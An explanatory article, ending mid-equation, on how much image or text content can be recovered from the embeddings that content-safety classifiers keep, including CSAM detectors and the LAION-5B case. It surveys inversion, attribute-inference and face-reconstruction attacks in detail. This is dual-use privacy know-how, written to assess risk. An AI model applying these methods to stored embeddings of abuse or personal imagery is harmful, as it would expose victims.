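# Information leakage from the embeddings of content-safety classifiers

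## What is a safety classifier's embedding, and why do people keep and share them?

A safety classifier is a trained model that scores an image or a text for harmful content. Social networks, storage services and people who assemble training data for AI run such models over billions of items. Most work in two steps. An encoder turns the item into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that is similar for similar inputs. A much smaller component, the classification head, then turns the embedding into a score. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *UnsafeBench*, describe conventional image safety classifiers as a feature extractor, such as the public model CLIP, with a component on top that sorts images into safe and unsafe.

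Companies and researchers often store, copy or publish embeddings of pictures that copyright, privacy or criminal law stops them from keeping. The hardest case is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal in most countries. Whether keeping an embedding is safe depends on how much of the picture somebody could recover from it. Nobody appears to have published a reconstruction from the embeddings of a deployed abuse-image classifier. The evidence therefore comes from related systems: the codes that platforms use to recognise copies of known images, one safety filter that its makers released, general-purpose image and text encoders, and classifiers that researchers trained on embeddings.

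### One photograph, from pixels to score

Take a photograph of a dog rolling in snow. NVIDIA's *NSFW Filter*, a component of the chip maker's software for cleaning image datasets (NSFW stands for "not safe for work"), would handle it in stages. One stage opens the file. The next passes it to CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures with their captions, so that a picture and a fitting caption land close together. This version of CLIP shrinks the photograph to a square of 224 by 224 pixels, which is 150,528 colour values, and returns 768 numbers. No single one of them need stand for "dog" or "snow". The content lies in the direction of the whole list, and the usual way to use a list is to compare it with another by cosine similarity:

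cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 when two lists point the same way and falls as they diverge.

In the last stage, the classification head, a small neural network of about 20 megabytes, turns the 768 numbers into one number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the picture is to be explicit. By default, the software drops any picture that scores above 0.5, so it keeps the picture of the dog.

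The head needs embeddings computed by an earlier stage and, as NVIDIA points out, cannot make them from raw images. Someone who keeps the embedding could delete the photograph after the second stage and still score it, or score it again next year with a better head. The head in this pipeline came from LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets. In *CLIP based NSFW Detector*, Schuhmann (2022) released it for anyone to use, along with the CLIP embeddings of its training images.

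### Score, embedding, hash and weights

A platform that has processed the dog may hold or expose four different things.

| | What it is | What its holder can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Score | One number for one item | Rank or block that item |
| Embedding | Hundreds of numbers for one item | Score the item again, compare it with others, search for similar items, train new detectors |
| Perceptual hash | A short code for one item that stays nearly the same when someone resizes, recompresses or lightly edits the image | Recognise copies of that item |
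| Weights | The numbers inside the encoder and the head, the same for every item | Run the classifier in private, without limit |

People most often confuse embeddings with hashes, since both are strings of numbers that stand in for a picture. Discord's *How We Leverage Machine Learning to Fight Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023) describes how hashes are used. When someone reports abuse imagery to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports, a Microsoft tool named PhotoDNA computes a hash, and the database stores the hash without the image. At the time, NCMEC's database held more than 6.3 million hashes, and databases around the world held more than 29 million. Companies often call such hashes irreversible, and researchers have tested that claim.

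A hash finds only copies of an image. If the dog's owner takes a second photograph a minute later from the other side, its hash will not match the original's, but its embedding will still be close. Platforms therefore need both. Jasper (2022), in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*, wrote that about 90% of the imagery Google reported matched previously identified material. Google relies on classifiers to find new material.

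### Why embeddings stay when the content cannot

Training new detectors is the most sensitive use. A company that finds CSAM has to report it, and few people may legally build a training set from it. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that standard AI safety methods assume access to data that child protection cannot allow. They write that providers may, in certain cases, extract embeddings from the CSAM they detect and train detectors on those. This would work because a classifier head needs only the embedding and its label.

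The claim is only one sentence long, though, and its cited source, Jasper's post, describes classifiers for new material and does not mention embeddings. Portnoff works at Thorn, a child-safety organisation that builds detection tools, so the claim probably has some basis, but it is unclear how common the practice is.

Roblox (2025), the gaming platform, gives a fuller public account of a text detector, Sentinel, which flags possible grooming of children in chat. Moderators label snippets of conversations that they have already removed for child endangerment. Software turns each snippet into an embedding and adds it to a "negative index", which held 13,000 examples in August 2025. A "positive index" holds ordinary chat from users with clean records. Sentinel embeds each new message and uses cosine similarity to measure which index it is closer to. "Where are you from?" is closer to the negative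 index. One such message triggers no action, but a run of them over time sends the case to a human analyst. Roblox credits Sentinel with helping its staff make about 1,200 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2025.

In this design, the stored embeddings serve as a classification head, so Roblox cannot discard them without losing the detector. Anyone who copied the whole detector would copy them too.

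Platforms also want to find near-duplicates and variations that hashes miss. Discord's engineers used an open-source image model to measure how similar two images are, then found that it also showed promise for detecting abuse images not yet in any database. Discord does not use the word "embedding", but comparing embeddings is the usual way to measure this similarity.

People also share embeddings to make a collection searchable. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) compiled links and captions for 5.85 billion pictures from the web, without distributing the pictures. They did release 9 terabytes of CLIP embeddings, about 1,500 bytes a picture, with an index for finding the nearest neighbours of any query. Researchers could therefore explore, cluster and filter the collection without downloading the images. In one of their examples, the query "A dog rolling in the snow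 at sunset" returns a picture captioned "sun snow dog". The same organisation had already released 400 million image embeddings with search indexes in *LAION-400M* (2021).

### How Stanford searched LAION-5B

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, used the embeddings in LAION-5B for a purpose the dataset's makers had not planned, which was to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in it. Thiel, who worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, could not lawfully look through the images, so he combined tools that did not require viewing them: PhotoDNA, exact cryptographic hashes, a classifier from Thorn, and nearest-neighbour queries on the embeddings.

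In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel explained how he used the queries. He sent links to PhotoDNA, which fetched and checked the images. Staff at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, who may lawfully view such material, confirmed the hits, because an unrelated image among them would have misdirected the next search. He then took the embeddings of the confirmed images, which were already in the dataset, and retrieved the entries closest to them. Those entries went back to PhotoDNA as new candidates. He said the matches shared a theme and did not merely look alike.

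For one portion of the dataset, MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that 27 matches led to 2,773 neighbours. About 1,954 of these were still online, and PhotoDNA recognised 88 more known images among them, or about one in 22. Across the whole dataset, the study found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside parties validated 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. That is one validated image per 5.8 million entries, so known images were far more concentrated among the neighbours, even allowing for images that nobody had recorded or that had gone offline.

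So the embeddings kept enough information about what the pictures showed to lead an investigator from one abuse image to others. LAION had made the embeddings and the index available to everyone, including people who wanted to find such images for themselves. It withdrew the dataset in December 2023.

### What could leak

The most serious leak would be the flagged item itself. In embedding inversion, someone recovers a message from its embedding in a store like Roblox's index, or a picture from its embedding. The recovery may be exact or approximate.

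An attacker may also infer facts about an item without reconstructing it, which is called attribute inference. With CLIP this needs no special technique. The search that matched a typed phrase to a picture of a dog already extracted a fact from an embedding, and the same comparison works on any stored CLIP embedding. The attacker embeds a phrase and measures its cosine similarity to the stored embedding to see how well the phrase fits the item.

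Identification is a narrower attack, in which the attacker has a set of known items and wants to know which of them produced a given embedding. In a dictionary attack, the attacker encodes many guesses and keeps the one whose embedding matches. Short, common chat messages are the obvious target because there are few plausible guesses to try.

Training data can leak from a classifier's weights or outputs, even if nobody obtains a stored embedding. Model inversion recovers information about what the training data looked like, and membership inference determines whether a particular item was in it. If providers do train detectors on embeddings of CSAM, every copy they share is derived from that material, and its weights may retain information about it.

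The list of things that a filter blocks can leak too. Qu and colleagues count 20 sensitive concepts, including "nude" and "porn", in the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. The released filter contains the embeddings of these concepts but not the words. Recovering the words exposes no victim, but it helps people find what the filter misses.

A list of specific items is far more dangerous. Thiel told Hendrix that simply deleting a few thousand links from a public dataset would have given readers a roadmap to the material, because the repository records every change. When LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, it removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and from Thiel. It removed tens of millions of other entries in the same step, so that comparing the old and new versions would not single out the dangerous links.

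### What the attacker has to work with

How much an attacker can learn from an embedding depends on what else they have. White-box access means having the encoder's weights. Anyone who downloaded LAION's embeddings could get this access, because OpenAI had released the CLIP model that produced them. With the weights, an attacker can embed any picture and calculate how changing the picture would change its embedding.

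Someone with black-box access to a classifier can only send inputs and see outputs. Google's Content Safety API works this way. Other organisations send it images and get help deciding which ones their reviewers should look at first, without needing Google's weights. When Jasper wrote about it, partners had used it to process more than four billion images in 30 days. A service that returned the embedding itself would give an attacker much more information than one that returned a score or a priority.

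An embedding-only attacker has only the numbers. For example, a thief who copied the 13,000 entries in Roblox's negative index could see which entries resemble one another, but could not tell what any of them meant without the encoder or a substitute for it. One possible substitute is embedding-space alignment, a learned map from one encoder's embeddings to another's. Often the attacker can guess the encoder, because many systems use the same few public ones, and a correct guess gives the attacker white-box access. NVIDIA's filter, LAION's tags and Stable Diffusion's filter all use CLIP.

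### Why a blurred picture can still do harm

A reconstruction that recovers only the colours and rough shapes of an abuse image may be a successful attack, even though the same result would look like a failure for an ordinary photograph. If a face, a school badge or an unusual bedroom wall is recognisable, someone who knows the child may need no more than that, even if the rest of the picture is a smear. In one case Google describes, its report of images from an elementary-school classroom led law enforcement to identify two of the children. Google does not say which clue identified them, and investigators had the full pictures, so the case does not prove that a blurred room would have been enough, though a neighbour or classmate would start out knowing far more than an investigator.

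Google also counts modified imagery as CSAM if it shows an identifiable minor in explicit conduct.

Embeddings can expose a victim even if no one reconstructs an image. According to the AI Incident Database, the nearest-neighbour queries in LAION-5B found related images of victims clustered together, so someone with only the embeddings could link several images to one child. Kale and colleagues describe how offenders already fine-tune image generators on existing abuse images to produce new ones of the same children, so even a rough reconstruction can contribute to further abuse.

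A sharp reconstruction brings a different danger, because some attacks fill in whatever the embedding omits with a generative prior, a learned model of what realistic pictures look like. The reconstructed face may be clear and plausible but wrong, and it may resemble a child who was never in the picture.

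## How much of the original content does an embedding keep?

A picture reconstructed from an embedding can be sharp but wrong. An embedding is far smaller than the original picture, so many pictures share the same embedding, and an attacker cannot tell from the embedding alone which one was the original. This gives less protection the more alike those pictures are. If every realistic picture that fits an embedding shows the same child in the same room, an attacker loses little by not recovering the exact pixels.

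### Counting the bits

A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values of 8 bits each, or about 1.57 million bits. An embedding of 512 numbers at 32 bits each has 16,384 bits, 96 times fewer. On average, at least 2^1,556,480 possible pictures therefore share each possible embedding, so nobody can recover an arbitrary picture exactly from its embedding.

Nearly all of those pictures are coloured static, however, and an attacker can ignore them. Far fewer are real photographs, though there is still more than one per embedding. Lossless compression, which exploits the regularities of real photographs, usually reduces them to between a third and a half of their raw size, which is still hundreds of thousands of bits. Many of those bits record camera noise and the exact position of every hair, which an attacker does not need in order to identify the person in the picture.

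Telling known items apart takes very few bits. Since log₂(1,000,000,000) ≈ 29.9, thirty bits are enough to pick one picture out of a billion. Thirty-three would cover the 5.85 billion entries of LAION-5B, whose published embeddings use about 12,000 bits per picture. A short code can therefore identify an item even if it holds too little information to reconstruct it, provided that someone already has the item to compare it with. Perceptual hashes work on this principle.

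An attacker can fail at one kind of recovery and succeed at another. For the photograph of the dog in the snow, exact recovery would return every pixel. Approximate recovery might return a blurred dog, a sharp picture of a similar dog, or just the words "dog" and "snow". Identification would reveal only that the embedding came from a particular file in the owner's album.

### Why a short text can come back word for word

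A short text contains far less information than a picture. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of perhaps 32,000. Each token takes about 15 bits to specify, so a 32-token message takes at most about 480 bits. An embedding of 768 numbers can hold about fifty times as much. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly from embeddings of this size. Two texts can in principle share an embedding, but the researchers found no evidence that this limited recovery.

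On a different encoder, from OpenAI, the attack recovered 61% of passages of about 32 tokens but only 8% of passages of about 81 tokens. Lack of room cannot explain the drop, because 81 tokens take about 1,200 bits and this encoder's 1,536 numbers take 49,000. Either the encoder dropped some of the wording or the attack could not recover it. Recovery does depend on the attack. On the embeddings that gave 92%, the same method with a narrower search recovered only 41%. A recovery rate is therefore a lower bound on how much of the content an embedding holds.

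Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, attacked three text encoders with the same method, using health-related prompts of 60 to 80 characters. Ignoring capital letters, they recovered 14.8% of the prompts from embeddings of 768 numbers, 31.6% from 1,024 and 47.4% from 1,536. Longer embeddings leaked more, but length may not be the cause, because the three encoders come from different makers and differ in many other ways. Morris and colleagues had recovered 92% from the same 768-number encoder, using a longer search and different texts.

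### A limit that no attack can pass

Information theory turns the counting argument into a rule about attacks. Call the picture X, its embedding Z, and whatever the attacker makes from the embedding X̂. If the attacker has nothing about this picture except Z, the data-processing inequality holds:

I(X; X̂) ≤ I(X; Z)

The mutual information I(X; Z) is the number of bits by which knowing the embedding Z reduces uncertainty about the original content X. Processing an embedding cannot add information about the original. The 512-number embedding can hold at most 16,384 bits of this information, and the true amount is normally lower.

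A reconstruction may still contain correct details that the embedding lacks, because the attacker knows what pictures usually look like. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, showed this by training a network to reconstruct colour photographs from an older, hand-designed description of pictures that records the directions of edges but no colour. Grass, trees, sea and sky often came out in the right colours, which the network had learned from other photographs. People sometimes stayed grey, and occasionally a colour was wrong.

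General experience of this kind cannot supply details that identify a victim, such as the pattern on a child's bedroom wall. Those details have to come from the embedding or from something else the attacker knows about the child.

Dosovitskiy and Brox also gave a precise meaning to the blur in a reconstruction. A network trained to minimise squared pixel error learns to return the average of all the natural pictures that could have produced the embedding:

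f(z) = E[X | Z = z]

An attacker who minimizes expected squared error reconstructs the average of the pictures consistent with the embedding. This average is sharp where those pictures agree and blurred where they differ. An attacker with a generative prior instead produces a single sharp picture from the same set, which looks better but has twice the expected squared error, even with a perfect prior.

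### What training keeps and what it discards

The inequality also applies inside an encoder, where each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output. A later layer can't contain more information about the picture than an earlier one, but how much information is lost depends on what the encoder learned to do.

Because CLIP learned from captions, its embeddings must keep most of what captions mention, such as objects, places, activities and styles. DINO, a family of encoders from Meta, learned without captions or labels, mainly by giving similar embeddings to different crops of the same picture. Users expect one such encoder to work for many tasks, which it can do only if its embeddings keep most of a picture's semantic content.

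An encoder trained end to end for one yes-or-no decision needs to keep only one bit. Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* that a classifier can fit its training data perfectly after discarding everything except the class. Brightness, pose and background are only distractions. But ordinary training doesn't reward the encoder for removing harmless details, so some of them may survive.

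### Inverting classifiers layer by layer

Early tests used networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a public collection of labelled pictures. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) took a close copy of AlexNet, the best-known classifier of the time, and searched for pictures that gave the same output as the original photograph at a chosen layer. They could recover the photograph almost exactly from the first few layers. The later convolutional layers, which still keep a grid of positions, gave faithful but increasingly fuzzy versions. The deep layers of 4,096 numbers gave pictures assembled from parts similar to those in the original, and the last 1,000 numbers gave five visibly different pictures of one scene. A photograph of a flamingo produced several flamingos in different places and sizes.

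Their search favored natural-looking pictures. When they weakened this preference, the average error in matching the last layer's numbers fell from 8.5% to 5.3%, but the pictures barely resembled anything natural. So the unrealistic pictures that the counting argument predicts do exist, and an attacker needs some notion of realism to avoid them.

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a separate decoder for each layer of an image classifier and recovered colours and rough positions from every layer, including the final class probabilities. Mahendran and Vedaldi had studied nearly the same network and concluded that its deepest layers keep just a sketch of the objects, which was too low an estimate. Recolouring a photograph of a red apple green or blue changed the reconstruction to match. Most of the detail recovered from the class probabilities came from the small probabilities of categories outside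 the network's top five guesses, so a service that returns a full list of class scores reveals more than one that returns only its best guess.

To separate the effect of layer size from the effect of the training objective, the researchers retrained the encoder and decoder together for reconstruction, keeping the layer sizes the same. The reconstruction error from the deep layers fell sharply, and the size of the drop estimates how much information the classification objective had discarded. In another test, they replaced each of the 4,096 numbers in one deep layer with a single bit, cutting the layer from 131,072 bits to 4,096, and the reconstructed images hardly changed. The stored size of an embedding can therefore greatly overstate how much information it holds, and rounding its numbers may protect very little.

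Teterwak and colleagues returned to the last layer with a better generative model, rebuilding pictures of 64 by 64 pixels from the logits, the 1,000 raw class scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. The rebuilt pictures kept colours, textures and backgrounds but lost left-right orientation, exact positions and the number of objects, such as hockey players. They suggest that orientation and position may disappear because the classifier is trained on flipped and shifted copies of each picture. With one classifier, the reconstruction turned a red T-shirt purple and changed its design, which could mislead someone trying to identify a person.

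In a small comparison using 64 pictures, four people judged these reconstructions closer to the original than those from Dosovitskiy and Brox's method 87.5% of the time, although both methods started from the same logits. They also preferred reconstructions from a robust classifier, one trained to resist deliberately altered inputs, to those from an ordinary classifier in 76.5% of comparisons. Hardening a safety filter against evasion in this way may therefore make its outputs easier to invert.

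All three studies used classifiers with 1,000 categories, many of them dog breeds, and telling these apart requires much more detail than a yes-or-no decision. A detector's single score has at most 32 bits, too few to hold a picture, but it is unclear how much of the picture the layers before the score keep.

### Measurements on modern encoders

Encoders such as CLIP and DINO divide a picture into patches and compute a vector for each patch, plus one summary vector for the whole picture. NVIDIA's filter and LAION's published files use the summary vector, while several of the strongest recent reconstructions start from the patch vectors.

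A common patch grid for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 14 by 14 patches with 768 numbers each. That is 150,528 numbers, exactly as many as the picture has colour values, so there is no compression. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) reports that decoders for the patch grids of frozen DINOv2 encoders matched or beat Stable Diffusion's image compressor. Quality was about the same for the small, medium and large encoders. The quality score compares a whole set of reconstructions with a set of originals, so it depends on realism as well as accuracy.

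The choice of layers affects how much an embedding keeps, even when its size stays the same. In *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) summed the patch grids from an encoder's last several layers. The sum is no larger than one grid, but it gave much better reconstructions than the last layer alone, because the earlier layers keep finer spatial structure. Some encoders also produce register tokens, extra vectors that belong to no patch. In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) cite analyses suggesting that these record lighting, blur and style. A company that saved an encoder's full output would keep all of this, though a detector usually needs only the summary vector.

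In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the training objective more cleanly than the early studies could. They compared SigLIP, which learned only to match pictures with text, with SigLIP2, which has the same architecture but also learned to write captions and fill in hidden parts of pictures. They trained identical decoders on 115,000 photographs and got closer reconstructions from SigLIP2 at all four resolutions. Reconstructions also improved at higher resolutions, although the ratio of embedding values to colour values stayed the same.

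Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, added noise to the outputs of different layers and tested how accurately they could reconstruct the original picture from each. They used 64 photographs and no pretrained generative model. Under heavy noise, they could still reconstruct the pictures accurately from the lower and middle layers of VGG19 (a classifier trained on ImageNet labels) and DINOv2, but only from the lower layers of CLIP.

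The summary vector keeps much less, at least of the exact appearance. In *Adapting Self-Supervised Representations as a Latent Space for Efficient Generation*, Gui, Schusterbauer and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder on the summary vector of a frozen encoder and got poor reconstructions. They then trained one small component, the learned starting value from which the encoder builds its summary, and kept the rest of the encoder frozen. The new vectors, typically of 768 numbers, gave faithful reconstructions with both DINOv2 and CLIP. So 768 numbers can hold a recognisable copy of a photograph, but an ordinary encoder leaves out much of that detail because its training doesn't require it.

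| What the attacker holds | Numbers | Bits at 32 per number | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits of a 1,000-category classifier | 1,000 | 32,000 | Colours, textures and backgrounds, but not orientation or counts (Teterwak and colleagues) |
| Summary vector of a frozen general encoder | 768 | 24,576 | Poor reconstructions (Gui and colleagues) |
| Summary vector after a small retraining | 768 | 24,576 | Faithful pictures (Gui and colleagues) |
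| Patch grid of a general encoder | 150,528 | 4,816,896 | Close copies with small local distortions (Allakhverdov and colleagues) |

*Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can recover objects and the relations between them from an image embedding without accurately reconstructing the picture. The researchers took single compressed vectors from several encoders, including CLIP and commercial ones from Google and Cohere. They mapped the vectors into the space of an encoder they controlled and looked up the closest descriptive tags. When they missed the exact tag, they often found one with a similar meaning, which was enough for a language model to write a fitting caption.

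### A frozen encoder or one trained end to end?

NVIDIA's filter uses CLIP unchanged, so its embedding of an explicit picture is the same one anyone else would get from that version of CLIP. The embedding contains everything CLIP keeps about the picture, including information the classifier head doesn't use. Training a detector end to end also changes the encoder, pushing its last layers towards separating safe from unsafe content.

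The evidence suggests that the embedding from the frozen general encoder leaks more than one from a detector trained end to end. The general encoder is trained to capture a broad range of content, and in both Dosovitskiy and Brox's retraining experiment and the comparison of SigLIP with SigLIP2, the training objective strongly affected how much of a picture survived. The case is weaker for intermediate layers, since VGG19, which was trained end to end on labels, retained pictures better in its middle layers than CLIP did. Engineers also commonly build end-to-end detectors by briefly fine-tuning a general encoder, which may leave much of the original content in the embedding.

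The frozen design is popular because its embeddings keep information that new heads can use, but a thief can use that information too. If a platform can train a head next year to spot school uniforms from the embeddings it stored this year, those embeddings already record whether a picture shows a school uniform. A thief with some labelled pictures of uniforms and access to the same encoder could train the same head. An embedding that kept only whether a picture is explicit would be much safer to store, but little more useful than the score.

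Researchers could measure the difference with harmless pictures by fine-tuning a copy of a general encoder on a question such as whether a picture contains a dog, then training the same decoder on embeddings from the original and from the copy. None of the studies above made that comparison, so the size of the difference for a yes-or-no detector is unknown.

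## How is an image recovered from its embedding?

Suppose an attacker has a copy of the 768-number CLIP embedding of the dog in the snow, but not the photograph itself. Researchers have published four kinds of attack, which differ mostly in what the attacker needs besides the embedding.

| Method | What the attacker needs | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The encoder's weights, or a great many queries to it | A picture whose embedding matches |
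| Trained decoder | Other pictures, with their embeddings from the same encoder | One best guess, often blurred |
| Conditioned generator | The same kind of pairs, and a pretrained image generator | A sharp picture, partly invented |
| Description | A vocabulary of tags, embedded in the same space | Words |

Every reconstruction described below started from a harmless picture: an everyday photograph, a scene, or a face from a public research collection.

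### Searching for a picture that matches

The attacker starts from a blank picture, embeds it, measures how far the result is from the stolen embedding, and changes the pixels to reduce the distance. Repeating this many times approximates a solution to

x̂ = argmin over x of [ d(f(x), z) + λ R(x) ]

Here f is the encoder, z is the stolen embedding, and d is a distance, such as one minus the cosine similarity. R(x) is a penalty that is large for images that look unnatural, and λ sets its weight relative to the distance. An attacker with white-box access can calculate which way to change every pixel at once, while one with black-box access has to try small changes and query the encoder after each one.

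Without R, the search tends to fail. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) started from a grey image and maximised its cosine similarity to the embedding of a photograph. With ordinary CLIP they got only noise, even though its embedding matched the photograph's. Changes too small for a person to notice can move an ordinary CLIP embedding a long way, so the search finds a meaningless pattern that matches before it finds a recognisable image.

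When they repeated the search on a copy of CLIP trained to resist small alterations to images, the recovered pictures had the right content. The same training also helps a safety filter resist evasion. Small alterations to explicit pictures cut one CLIP-based detector's accuracy on them from 91.6% to 4.2%, but the hardened version was still 75% accurate. A platform that hardens its encoder against evasion therefore also makes it easier to recover images from its embeddings, in line with what Teterwak and colleagues found for classifier scores.

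The noise recovered from ordinary CLIP is weak evidence of safety, because an attacker can add a term to the search that rewards realistic images. Onoo and colleagues did this by making the image the output of an untrained network, whose structure favours smooth, coherent images. The network had not learned from any photographs, so the correct details in their reconstructions must have come from the encoder. However, this kind of search has worked best on the large outputs of lower and middle layers, which a platform has less reason to store than the final embedding.

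### Training a decoder on pairs

An attacker who can send pictures to the encoder can embed a collection of ordinary photographs and train a decoder network to reconstruct each photograph from its embedding. The decoder then works on embeddings of pictures the attacker has never seen. Training takes the most compute, and inverting each stolen embedding afterwards takes little, whereas a search has to start over for each one.

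*Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an attacker who has one leaked face embedding and only black-box access to the encoder. The attacker trains on faces from the internet or on synthetic faces, without needing a photograph of the victim or any of the encoder's training data.

A decoder's output depends on its training pictures as well as on the embedding. A decoder trained only on dogs will produce dogs, whatever the embedding holds. One way to separate these influences is to alter the embedding and see whether the output changes to match. Allakhverdov and colleagues did this with patch vectors and found that rotating them in a particular way changed the colours in the rebuilt picture predictably, so the decoder was getting colour from the vectors and not just from its training.

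Other results are harder to interpret. Drexlin and colleagues trained a decoder on only the four register tokens of a DINOv2 encoder, without its patch or summary vectors. They chose the five examples in the main paper after inspecting the outputs. Their training images also came from only 100 categories, so the decoder had seen many images like the ones it had to reconstruct. The examples show how well an image can be reconstructed from four vectors in a good case, but not in a typical one.

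### Steering an image generator

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. To use one for inversion, an attacker trains a small add-on that feeds the embedding into every step, so that the final picture matches the embedding. The diffusion model can already generate fur, snow and faces, so the attacker has much less to train than with a decoder trained from scratch.

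*TrustCLIP* (Athanasiou, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works on undefended CLIP features before testing a defence. On photographs of scenes such as kitchens and cockpits, the reconstructions showed recognisable faces, clothing and pets. They matched the originals poorly pixel by pixel, with an average score of 13.6 decibels, or a typical error of about a fifth of the full brightness range. Their average was 0.215 on DreamSim, which measures how different two pictures look to people, with 0 meaning identical.

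They also tried an ordinary decoder on undefended CLIP features. It scored better than the generator on pixels, at 14.4 decibels, and worse on DreamSim, at 0.36. The two tests may not have used the same pictures, but we would expect this pattern if a decoder averages the possible pictures and a generator picks one.

A test with added noise showed that the resemblance depended heavily on the features. On 500 pictures, the clean features gave a DreamSim distance of 0.34. Noise heavy enough to cut scene-recognition accuracy from 83.9% to 17.4% doubled the distance to 0.68, although some of the increase may have come from giving the generator inputs unlike any it had seen in training. Swapping in the features of a different kitchen would be a cleaner test, since the generator would still receive normal input.

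The attacker in this study had a whole sequence of feature vectors for each picture, so the result applies to a service that sends or caches an encoder's full output. It is weaker evidence about the single summary vectors in LAION's files.

### Rebuilding a face

Face-recognition encoders are a special case because training places photographs of the same person close together and photographs of different people far apart, so the embedding has to keep whatever distinguishes one face from another. An attacker usually wants a picture that people or other recognition systems will identify as the victim, even if it doesn't resemble the original photograph.

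Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DiffMI*, combined search with a generator. They kept a pretrained face generator G fixed and searched over u, the random noise from which it starts:

maximise over u: cos( F(G(u)), z )

F is the face encoder and z is the stolen embedding. The generator G has learned to draw faces, so it replaces the realism term, but only while its input u still looks like ordinary random noise. If the search pushes u too far, G produces halos and patchy skin. The researchers therefore started from random faces that already resembled the target and kept the changes small. They stopped once the match was as close as any between two real photographs of one person, because going further made other recognition systems recognise the result less often. The main version of the attack needs white-box access to the encoder, and a slower version works by querying it.

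They tested it on 1,000 photographs of 100 people from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection. Two of the four systems they attacked had been designed to resist inversion. Against these, the rebuilt face matched other photographs of the same person 84.4% and 92.9% of the time.

Those figures are averages over four recognition systems, including the one under attack, whose quirks the search could exploit. Averaged over only the other three, the rates are about 79.6% and 90.7%. The thresholds were also fairly lenient, set so that false matches and false rejections were about equally common. A bank would probably require a closer match.

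For the system with the 92.9% rate, random faces from the same generator matched the targets 0.09% of the time, and real photographs of the right person matched 99.5% of the time, so nearly all of the success came from the embedding. On a collection of celebrity photographs, random faces matched more often, at 4.7%, probably because the generator had learned from pictures in that same collection. An attack needs a baseline for each test set because a generator trained on pictures like the victim's can produce some matches without the embedding.

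People could recognise the faces too. Ten participants matched each reconstruction to one of three candidates, with distractors picked to look somewhat similar. They were right 80.5% of the time on Labeled Faces in the Wild, where guessing would give 33%.

A successful reconstruction does not show that the face embedding recorded everything in the image. Identity tests do not check a rebuilt portrait's hair, lighting or background. Earlier reconstructions also had over-smoothed eyes, noses and mouths, so *CLIP-FTI* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) combines the stolen embedding with separate information about facial features from CLIP. The resulting faces were sharper, and face recognition systems identified them more accurately. This makes the attack more dangerous, but the sharper features are poor evidence of what the stolen embedding held.

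**General encoders.** Safety classifiers mostly use encoders that were not trained to recognise faces, and face attacks work far less well on these. In *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026), George, Yeh and colleagues at the identity-verification company Persona ran DiffMI and three other face attacks on both kinds of encoder. Against a face-recognition encoder, 67% to 100% of the reconstructions passed as the right person, depending on the attack. Against CLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3 and SSCD (an encoder built to detect copied images), DiffMI's success rate was at or near zero, and the other attacks reached only low single-digit percentages.

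CLIP embeddings hold some information about identity. In a separate test, the researchers trained a simple model to decide whether two embeddings came from images of the same person, with a target of one false match in 10,000. On celebrity photographs, it recognised 16% to 20% of the true pairs from CLIP embeddings, compared with about 94% from face-encoder embeddings. The attacks did not recover a recognisable face from this weaker signal. George and colleagues warn that a failed inversion proves little, since a better generator or a longer search might succeed.

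This seems to conflict with the recognisable faces that Athanasiou and colleagues obtained from CLIP. The results probably differ because they used many vectors for each picture. They also judged the faces by eye and by overall similarity, and did not use a face-recognition system to check whether the person was the same. The negative result is more relevant to a store that holds one CLIP vector per picture, but it covers only faces.

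### Translating one encoder's embeddings into another's

All of these attacks assume that the attacker can run or query the encoder that produced the stolen embedding. An attacker without that access can use embedding-space alignment to translate the embedding into the space of an encoder they control, for which they already have the weights, a decoder or a list of embedded tags.

The translation can be a single matrix. Suppose the attacker has b pictures along with the victim's embedding of each one. They embed the same pictures with their own encoder and stack the results into two tables. Each row of E_V is the victim's embedding of one picture, with m numbers, and the same row of E_A is the attacker's embedding of that picture, with n numbers. The attacker wants a matrix W, with m rows and n columns, that turns one table into the other as accurately as possible:

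minimise over W: ‖E_A − E_V W‖²

This is ordinary least squares, the method that fits a straight line through points. The error is a bowl-shaped function of W, so its lowest point is where the derivative, 2 E_Vᵀ(E_V W − E_A), equals zero. That gives

E_Vᵀ E_V W = E_Vᵀ E_A

and, if E_Vᵀ E_V has an inverse,

W = (E_Vᵀ E_V)⁻¹ E_Vᵀ E_A

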